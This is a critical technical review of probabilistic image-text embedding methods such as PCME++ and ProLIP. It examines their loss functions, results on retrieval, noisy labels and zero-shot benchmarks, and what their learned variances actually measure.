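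In a search, the query's variance adds the same amount to its distance from every candidate, so it cannot change their order, but the candidates' variances can. Suppose the squared distance between means is 0.30 for caption A and 0.25 for caption B, and their total variances are 0.05 and 0.15. Leaving out the query's variance, A's distance is 0.35 and B's is 0.40, so A ranks higher even though B's mean is closer to the query's.

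In practice this rarely matters. Chun tested the same trained model with both search methods. The RSUM, the sum of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 in both directions (maximum 600), was 536.3 with the means alone and 537.3 with CSD. The mAP@R was 40.2% with both.

Because variance plays a small role, large-scale search is easy. Chun builds an ordinary index of the means, retrieves the nearest candidates and reorders them by CSD. Adding one coordinate to each vector, equal to the square root of the total variance for a candidate and zero for the query, would make the reordering unnecessary. The ordinary squared distance would then rank the candidates exactly as CSD does.

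### Softer labels for false negatives

CSD keeps the gradient alive, but for a false negative that gradient points the wrong way. PCME++ therefore softens some of the labels.

When a caption is at least as close to an image as the image's own caption, PCME++ treats it as a pseudo-positive. An additional loss, with a weight of 0.1, treats the pair as a match, while the main loss still treats it as a non-match. Their sum is lowest at a match probability of $p = 0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, so the additional loss weakens the wrong label but doesn't reverse it. Nearly all of the 16,384 pairs in a batch were pseudo-positives at the first training step, but only about 260, or two per image, were after one pass through the data.

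PCME++ also mixes a quarter of the images in each batch with Mixup or CutMix, but leaves the captions unmixed. If 70% of a mixed image comes from a photograph, that photograph's caption gets the label $m = 0.7$, and the loss becomes $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$.

Soft labels are easy to use here because the loss treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and changing one label leaves the other pairs alone. The usual alternative in image-text matching is a triplet loss with hardest negative mining. For an image $z_v$, its caption $z_t$ and the closest non-matching caption in the batch $z_n$, the loss is

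$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert z_v - z_t\rVert - \lVert z_v - z_n\rVert + 0.2\right)$$

The loss needs one clear match and one clear non-match, so it can't use a pair labelled 0.6. It is also especially vulnerable to false negatives, because a caption that fits the image but is labelled a non-match is likely to be the closest non-match. Even so, it consistently outperformed a contrastive loss on COCO in the experiments of *Do Lessons from Metric Learning Generalize to Image-Caption Retrieval?* (2022).

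Chun calls soft labels "a little bit tricky" for contrastive losses too, because all the captions in a batch share one set of probabilities. The obstacle is minor, though. *Cross-Modal and Uni-Modal Soft-Label Alignment for Image-Text Retrieval* (2024) describes a way to add soft labels to CLIP, which uses point embeddings, and reports that CLIP's average score on ECCV Caption rose from 52.6 to 54.5. Soft labels are therefore more a reason to use a loss that can accept them than a reason to represent images and captions as distributions.

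### Results on COCO

PCME++ starts from CLIP's pretrained image and text networks. It copies the last layer of each, so that one copy outputs the mean and the other the logarithm of the variances. Chun fine-tuned it on COCO alongside several rivals with the same pretrained networks. The strongest was VSE∞, a 2021 method with point embeddings and hardest negative mining. InfoNCE is the contrastive loss with which OpenAI trained CLIP. The scores are mAP@R on ECCV Caption, averaged over both search directions:

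| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 26.8 | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| VSE∞ | 40.0 | 41.7 | 20.2 |
| InfoNCE | 39.0 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| PCME | 39.1 | 41.0 | 41.2 |
| PCME++ trained with points | 39.5 | 41.2 | – |
| PCME++ | 40.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |

(ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. ViT-L/14 has almost three times as many parameters as either.)

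With ViT-B/32, PCME++ and VSE∞ are tied. Compared with point embeddings, distributions raised text-to-image mAP@R by 1.0 points with ViT-B/32 and 1.2 with ViT-B/16, clearly more than the standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 over three runs. The image-to-text gains were 0.2 and 0.5 points. Recall@1 on COCO hardly changed.

PCME++ also borrows from VSE∞ a learned way of pooling the features of patches and words. This component has nothing to do with uncertainty, but removing it lowers mAP@R from 40.0% to 37.4%, more than twice the 1.2 points that the VIB loss, pseudo-positives and image mixing added together.

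The ViT-L/14 results, which look the most favourable to distributions, may overstate their advantage, because Chun chose the learning rate and other optimisation settings for VSE∞ with ViT-B/32 and kept them for every other model. VSE∞ with ViT-L/14 scored below a CLIP model that had not been fine-tuned, which suggests that the settings were wrong for it. Chun concludes in his conference poster that deterministic methods overfit as the network grows and probabilistic ones do not. But hardest negative mining does not always fail with strong networks. *Learning Image-Text Matching with Optimal Partial Transport* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which VSE∞'s RSUM rises from 527.5 to 544.6 with a stronger image network, a ResNeXt-101. In Chun's evaluation, that ResNeXt version has an mAP@R of 42.4%, slightly above PCME++ with ViT-L/14.

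The other methods may also have compared each image with far fewer captions than InfoNCE did. The training commands that Chun published split the ViT-L/14 batch into 16 pairs on each of eight processors, and only the InfoNCE command has an option to pool them.

PCME and PCME++ worked with settings under which VSE∞ failed, which is useful to anyone who cannot afford to tune a large model. It is unclear whether the variances are the reason, because Chun reports no ViT-L/14 model that combines the same pairwise loss with point embeddings.

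### Training on shuffled pairs

Chun also shuffled some of the image-caption pairs in the training set. This creates the opposite error from a false negative, since the labels now call many unrelated pairs matches. The RSUM scores with ViT-B/32 were:

| Method | No shuffling | 20% shuffled | 50% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSE∞ | 536.5 | 518.6 | 394.1 |
| InfoNCE | 532.6 | 514.6 | 499.5 |
| PCME | 532.0 | 520.7 | 508.0 |
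| PCME++ | 537.0 | 524.6 | 511.0 |
| DECL | – | 518.2 | 513.5 |

DECL was designed for such noise, and its scores come from its own paper. PCME++ scores close to DECL, though it wasn't designed for this task. However, Chun turned pseudo-positives off for the 50% test. With pseudo-positives at their usual weight, PCME++ scored 503.9, lower than PCME. Chun made this choice using a clean validation set, which someone with badly mislabelled data may not have.

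Most of the gap to VSE∞ seems to come from hardest negative mining, because InfoNCE, which also uses points, loses far less. Li, Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a later comparison with ViT-B/32, in *One-step Noisy Label Mitigation* (2024). With half the pairs shuffled, image-to-text Recall@1 on COCO 5K was 22.4% for VSE∞, 52.5% for PCME++ and 54.1% for fine-tuned CLIP. On the 1,000-image test, PCME++ was slightly ahead of CLIP. Their own method uses a pretrained CLIP to judge how well each training pair matches, and gives doubtful pairs less weight. It reached 64.0% on COCO 5K, so detecting the bad pairs helped much more than representing items as distributions.

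### Variance as a warning, and as a filter for prompts

As with PCME, recall falls as variance rises. Chun reports a correlation of −0.94 between an item's total variance and average Recall@1, and −0.76 without the VIB loss. He writes that the correlation is weakest without that loss, but his table shows a weaker one, −0.70, when the VIB weight is one-tenth of the one he chose. If he averaged over ten groups of queries, as in his plot of the same relationship, the −0.94 describes the groups, and variance may predict the success of a single search much less well. The earlier caveat about COCO's missing labels applies here too.

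Chun also used the variance in zero-shot classification, where a model sorts images into classes by comparing them with sentences such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP's developers wrote 80 templates for these sentences, including "a blurry photo of a {}" and "a tattoo of a {}", and averaged the resulting embeddings. Some templates suit a class badly, and Chun tried to filter these out by discarding the ones with the highest variance for that class.

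For this test he trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch on three web datasets, using both the PCME++ loss and CLIP's contrastive loss (InfoNCE) because the PCME++ loss alone gave much worse accuracy. With all 80 templates, the model classified 34.22% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 35.50% for a model trained with InfoNCE alone. Keeping the same number of low-variance templates for every class added at most 0.04 points. Choosing the best number separately for each class raised accuracy to 41.82%.

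But Chun chose those numbers on the same images that he used to measure accuracy. With 1,000 classes and up to 80 options for each, this search can produce a large gain by chance, and he acknowledges that the result is not truly zero-shot. He did not repeat the search with the templates in random order, which would show how much of the gain comes from the variance. The shared cut-off is far less prone to this kind of overfitting, and it barely improved accuracy. Longer training was a more dependable way to reach the same accuracy. The model card that Chun (2024) published with a later version reports 41.81%, up from 34.64% for the earlier one.

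## ProLIP, and what the learned variance measures

PCME++ relied on CLIP's pretrained networks in its COCO experiments and on CLIP's contrastive loss when trained from scratch. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, introduced ProLIP, a model that needs neither. ProLIP is trained from scratch on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion image-text pairs from the web, without a loss for point embeddings.

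### Why PCME++ did not scale

Training with the PCME++ loss was slow or unstable on large datasets. In a smaller test, with 96 million training samples, a network trained with that loss alone scored 0.1% on ImageNet, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The same network reached 36.1% with CLIP's loss added. Training with ProLIP's loss alone gave 37.4%, and training with CLIP's loss alone gave 35.5%.

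ProLIP computes the logit of a match as

$$l = a\left(\mu_v\cdot\mu_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_{v,i}^2+\sigma_{t,i}^2)\right) + b$$

The loss is $-\log s(l)$ for a match and $-\log s(-l)$ for a non-match. This log-sigmoid loss comes from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a non-match.

Chun and colleagues give two reasons why it trains better. PCME++ squares the differences between mean vectors, which causes rounding errors when the means are close, and the gradients of its cross-entropy loss vanish too fast. The second reason is puzzling, because the two losses are the same function. Since $1-s(l) = s(-l)$, PCME++'s cross-entropy is already a log-sigmoid loss. For mean vectors of length 1, CSD equals 2 minus twice the bracketed expression above, so the new logit is the old one with different values of $a$ and $b$.

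The improvement must therefore come from rounding, from the starting values of $a$ and $b$, or from some other detail of training, and the experiments don't separate these causes. The starting values could matter a lot. With PCME++'s values, an unrelated pair starts with a match probability of about 0.007. ProLIP's batches contain 16,384 pairs, so these probabilities would add up to about 110 for each image and could outweigh its one match. With SigLIP's values, which ProLIP uses, they add up to 0.7.

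ProLIP also computes the variance with fewer additional parameters than PCME++, 0.3 million instead of 20.7 million with ViT-B/16. Vision transformers like this one cut the picture into patches and add one extra token, whose output becomes the embedding. ProLIP adds a second extra token, whose output becomes the logarithm of the variances. Each variance starts at about 0.00005, so the model is close to a point model when training begins.

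### The inclusion loss

The variances that this loss produced were often counterintuitive. A caption as vague as "photo" should cover nearly all photographs, but its variance was sometimes small. Chun and colleagues therefore added an inclusion loss, which uses a score for whether one distribution, with density $p_1$, lies inside another, with density $p_2$:

$$H(Z_1 \subset Z_2) = \log\int p_1^2\,p_2\,dx - \log\int p_1\,p_2^2\,dx$$

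Squaring a density emphasises its peak, so the first integral is large when $p_2$ is high near the peak of $p_1$. The loss is $-\log s(cH)$, where $c$ is a fixed positive constant, and it falls as $H$ rises.

For example, two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4 give integrals of 0.053 and 0.032, so $H$ is 0.49 and the narrow distribution counts as included in the wide one. Swapping the distributions gives −0.49.

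Now move the means 10 apart, so that the two barely overlap. $H$ should become negative, but it rises to 6.05. For means a distance $\delta$ apart and $r = \sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$, the integrals give

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{r(r+2)}{2r+1} + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2/2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2+\sigma_1^2/2}\right)$$

Both terms are positive when the second variance is larger and negative when it is smaller, so in one dimension the test only compares variances. With many dimensions the scores add up, so a distribution with the larger variance in every dimension always counts as including the other, however far apart they are. Chun and colleagues write that the score is negative whenever neither distribution includes the other. That cannot be true for both orderings of the pair, because swapping the distributions flips the sign.

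ProLIP uses the loss in two places. It trains a caption's distribution to include its image's, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. It also trains the distribution of a masked input, with 75% of its patches or words hidden, to include that of the original. In practice, the loss mainly gives the less informative input the larger variance in both cases, while the matching loss brings the means together.

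### Accuracy

The table gives zero-shot results for ViT-B/16 models, in per cent. "Samples seen" counts an image again each time it reappears in training.

| Model | Samples seen | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.28 billion | 67.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SigLIP | 1.28 billion | 67.4 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| ProLIP without inclusion losses | 1.28 billion | 67.0 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
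| ProLIP | 1.28 billion | 67.8 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| ProLIP | 12.8 billion | 74.6 | 59.6 | 63.3 |

SigLIP is the fairest comparison because it uses nearly the same loss but represents inputs as points. ProLIP's lead of 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet is small, and it disappears without the inclusion losses. The 57.9% average is the best result from seven settings of two constants in the inclusion loss. Averages across those settings ranged from 56.6% to 57.9%, a wider spread than the gap between ProLIP and either rival. ProLIP thus matches point models at this scale, which PCME++ could not do, but shows little sign of beating them. A comparable CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion samples scores 73.5%.

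Chun and colleagues lacked the resources to train much larger models from scratch, so they converted existing ones. The ImageNet accuracy of a large SigLIP model fell from 82.0% to 79.3% after conversion, though they had also simplified its architecture and fixed the image size. A follow-up by Chun and Sangdoo Yun, LongProLIP (2025), raises the maximum text length from 64 to 256 tokens. In early tests, fine-tuning only on long captions considerably lowered performance on general zero-shot tasks.

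As with PCME++, filtering prompt templates by variance hardly helped, adding 0.03 or 0.07 points depending on the rule. Reweighting the templates with labelled images worked better. This method treats a class's 80 prompts as Gaussians in a mixture and finds the weights that best fit the embeddings of a few images from the class. Accuracy rose to 75.6% with five labelled images per class and 75.8% with nine. The weights look sensible. For the black-footed ferret class, whose pictures mostly show pets, "a photo of my black-footed ferret" received half the weight.

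The learned variances probably contribute little to this gain. To keep the calculation stable, the method adds a constant to every variance. Chun and colleagues give only one value for it, 0.02. Even captions that ProLIP rates highly uncertain have a total variance of only about 0.04, or 0.00005 in each of the 768 dimensions. The constant is hundreds of times larger than this per-dimension variance, so all 80 Gaussians have almost the same width. The weights depend mostly on the means and the labelled images, and a point model with a fixed width might do as well. Without labels, the gain was 0.12 points.

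### What raises the variance

Short, general captions have the most variance. In a web dataset of about three million captions, "film series" had the highest. A long string of repeated phrases about invoice templates also scored high, so length isn't the only factor. Chun and colleagues tested the pattern on HierarCaps, where each image has four captions running from general ("water sports") to specific ("kite surfer in the air on top of a red board"). Variance fell from one caption to the next 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They call this a virtual human study because people had checked the captions and confirmed their order, though nobody rated the variances.

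Images of a single object on a white background tend to have high variance, while busy scenes tend to have low variance. For a more systematic test, the group cut the three largest segments out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto a blank canvas one at a time. Over 70% of the originals passed the inclusion test against these reduced versions, where chance is again 50%. The average variance differed little, at 0.014 for the originals and 0.015 for the reduced images.

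How much of this did ProLIP learn from data? The small test with 96 million samples gives part of the answer:

| Training loss | Average image variance | Average caption variance |
|---|---|---|
| PCME++ and CLIP losses | 0.255 | 0.212 |
| ProLIP, no inclusion losses | 0.328 | 0.075 |
| ProLIP, masked input includes original | 0.332 | 0.061 |
| ProLIP, caption includes image | 0.008 | 0.232 |
| ProLIP, both inclusion losses | 0.009 | 0.225 |

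Images had more variance than captions when the models were trained without the loss that makes captions include images, and adding the loss reversed this. At least in these small models, then, ProLIP's higher variance for text comes from its designers' choice of loss, not from the data alone. Chun and colleagues caution that variances may need longer training to become accurate.

It is harder to tell whether the link between vagueness and variance comes from the loss or the data. The masking loss trains it directly, and Chun and colleagues don't report the HierarCaps order without that loss. But Pishdad and colleagues had found lower variance for more detailed captions in a model with no inclusion loss, so a model can learn at least some of the link from data. Whether simple or crowded images should have higher variance depends on how the captions are written. A picture with few objects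 fits more captions if annotators list every object, but a crowded picture fits more if each annotator picks a different object.

A recent application to audio shows more clearly that what the variance measures is partly a design choice. Nakagome, Lee and Chung (2026) applied ProLIP's losses to sound recordings and their captions in *MixProLAP*. They argue that masking works poorly for sound because it can delete a gunshot entirely but leave steady rain unchanged. Instead, they mix two recordings, join the captions with a word such as "and", and train the model to treat the mixture as including each part. A joined caption should then have more variance than either half, even though it is more specific, whereas ProLIP's masking teaches the opposite. Among ordinary captions, variance still fell with length.

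On the AudioCaps dataset, MixProLAP had higher audio-to-text Recall@1 than a comparable point model (26.9% vs. 24.2%) but lower text-to-audio Recall@1 (25.5% vs. 26.9%). MixProLAP also outperformed masking in both directions.

### A theorem about the correct variance

Chun and colleagues cite *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023), which proves that probabilistic training can recover the true aleatoric uncertainty. The proof assumes that each input is generated by a hidden vector on a sphere. A blurred image could have come from several vectors, which are assumed to follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a single round bump on the sphere defined by its centre and concentration. The proof also assumes that the hidden vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, and that matching inputs come from nearby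 vectors and non-matches from random ones.

According to the theorem, an encoder that minimises the MCInfoNCE loss with unlimited non-matches recovers every input's true concentration, and its true centre up to a rotation of the whole sphere. MCInfoNCE averages the contrastive match probability over random samples before taking the logarithm. The loss reaches its minimum only if the model's probability that two inputs match equals the true probability for every pair. That probability depends only on the two concentrations and the angle between the two centres, and Kirchhof and colleagues show that these must then equal their true values too.

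The theorem allows for false negatives, since randomly drawn non-matches already include some. But web photographs are not evenly distributed, and images and captions come from two different processes. The loss is a bigger problem because the matching loss alone doesn't determine an item's variance. With CSD, a change in variance can offset a change in distance. In ProLIP, one inclusion loss changed the average image variance by a factor of 43. At most one of the two averages can be correct, and we can't use the theorem to determine which.

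Kirchhof and colleagues still got sensible results when they used the wrong family of distributions, so some assumptions can fail without much harm. However, they kept their own loss in those tests. The theorem shows that a probabilistic model can learn correct uncertainty, but it does not guarantee that PCME++ or ProLIP does.

### Variance and wrong predictions

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on error detection, which means using an uncertainty score to identify an image classifier's wrong predictions. The metric was AuROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction is scored as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The simplest baseline, maximum softmax, uses the classifier's probability for its top class as the score.

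| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Food | Satellite images | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, maximum softmax | 80.71 | 86.26 | 87.05 | 63.25 | 76.98 |
| PCME++ | 77.31 | 80.05 | 87.60 | 89.31 | 82.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, maximum softmax | 84.21 | 93.49 | 91.43 | 76.21 | 79.96 |
| ProLIP | 70.57 | 80.67 | 77.05 | 62.42 | 78.96 |
| Lin and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.01 | 98.25 | 94.02 | 97.64 | 92.61 |

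ProLIP does worse than the baseline on all five datasets, and PCME++ does worse on two. The first three baseline figures for ViT-B/16 are doubtful, because Lin and colleagues report the same figures for SigLIP. On those three datasets, ProLIP also does worse than a slightly adjusted softmax score, which gives 81.28, 85.41 and 89.21. This adjusted score is within 0.02 points of the baseline on the other two datasets.

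The PCME++ results are not directly comparable with the others, because Lin and colleagues probably fine-tuned the model on each dataset. They don't describe how they trained it, but it classifies 98.75% of the satellite images correctly, compared with 35.99% for CLIP. Fine-tuning would leave it with far fewer errors, and different ones. They probably used ProLIP unchanged, since its accuracy is close to that of the released model on most of the datasets. Lin and colleagues' own method fits a Gaussian to the image embeddings of each class, which requires labelled images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, it scored 68.83, below the 76.14 of maximum softmax.

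Lin and colleagues also don't say which ProLIP score they used, but it can hardly have been the image variance alone. Chun and colleagues found that ProLIP is more often wrong on ImageNet images with low variance, with a correlation of +0.98 between variance and accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the correlation was −0.98. Image variance would therefore predict errors on ImageNet worse than guessing, whereas the AuROC of 70.57 is well above chance. This makes the test better evidence about ProLIP's match scores than about its variance.

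The ProLIP paper explains the ImageNet result by distinguishing how ambiguous an input is from whether the prediction is wrong. A clock on a white background fits many captions, from "clock" to a product description, but belongs to one obvious class. A crowded street may fit fewer captions and still be hard to label with one word. The distinction is sound, but it weakens the case for using variance as a general warning. PCME and PCME++ had supported that use by showing that recall falls as variance rises. Variance also barely changed under a deliberate attack. A single attack step cut ProLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 20.0% on 1,000 images, while the average variance went from 0.0147 to 0.0149.

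Later work from Chun's group at Princeton also suggests that estimating ambiguity is not enough to find errors. *CoMet* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images into the breadth of the question and the share of its possible answers that the image leaves open. If a question about a letter has 26 equally likely answers and the image rules out all but two, the parts are $\log 26$ and $\log(2/26)$, which sum to $\log 2$. A small network trained to estimate these quantities had an average AuROC of 59.2% at detecting errors. Adapting it with examples from two of the benchmarks raised this to 79.8%, but a similar network trained only on those examples reached 77.5%, so estimating ambiguity helped only a little.

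### One Gaussian per item

"A mouse" can mean an animal or a computer accessory, so the matching images form two clusters. A single Gaussian has to cover both clusters and the gap between them. A mixture of two Gaussians could cover each cluster separately, but Chun and colleagues argue that mixtures are unnecessary when the embedding has enough dimensions. They show that the CSD between two such mixtures equals, up to a constant factor, the CSD between two single Gaussians with four times as many dimensions.

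The equality is correct, but it means that CSD gives two separate clusters the same score as one wide cloud with the same mean and total variance. If the clusters lie at −1 and 1 along some direction, the caption's mean is 0. An image at 0, which shows neither kind of mouse, then gets a better score than an image from either cluster. PVSE can avoid this because it represents each item with several points and scores the closest pair. Other families of distributions would also need a new inclusion loss, since the formula above holds only for Gaussians.

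### Multiplicity beyond embeddings

Chun has become cautious about probabilistic embeddings. In their position paper for ICML 2026, Chun and Russakovsky write that the gains "remain modest in real-world applications" and that the practical value is still debatable. They are no more enthusiastic about the alternatives, writing that pseudo-positives and mixed labels have had limited effect, that methods for noisy labels have shown negligible benefits over ordinary contrastive training, and that models with several points per item remain unproven at scale.

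They nevertheless argue that multiplicity is unavoidable, and trace it to three sources. People can photograph and describe the same scene in many ways. A writer selects only a few of the details that a photograph records. What counts as a match also depends on the task; for example, the sound of an off-screen television may or may not belong to a video of a cat. Better labelling can reduce the problem, but only by fixing a narrow definition of a match, which makes the data less useful for other purposes. They cite the collapse of VSE∞ with ViT-L/14 as evidence that ignoring multiplicity harms large models, but poor training settings may have caused that collapse.

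Chun and Russakovsky extend the argument to models that generate text. Training usually provides one reference answer per question, which they say lowers the probability of other valid answers and makes the output less varied. This doesn't always follow. If a question has two good answers and each appears in half of its training examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The concern is stronger when a model memorises individual examples or all the reference answers follow the same style.

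Few of their proposals require distributions. They want benchmark designers to state what counts as a match, have people check several candidates per query, and use measures such as mAP@R. For training, they suggest losses that allow for several matches or treat unlabelled pairs as unknown. They also advise dataset builders to filter out vague captions and not to rely on a single model such as CLIP to select machine-written captions, because repeated rounds of writing and filtering could remove valid but unusual descriptions.
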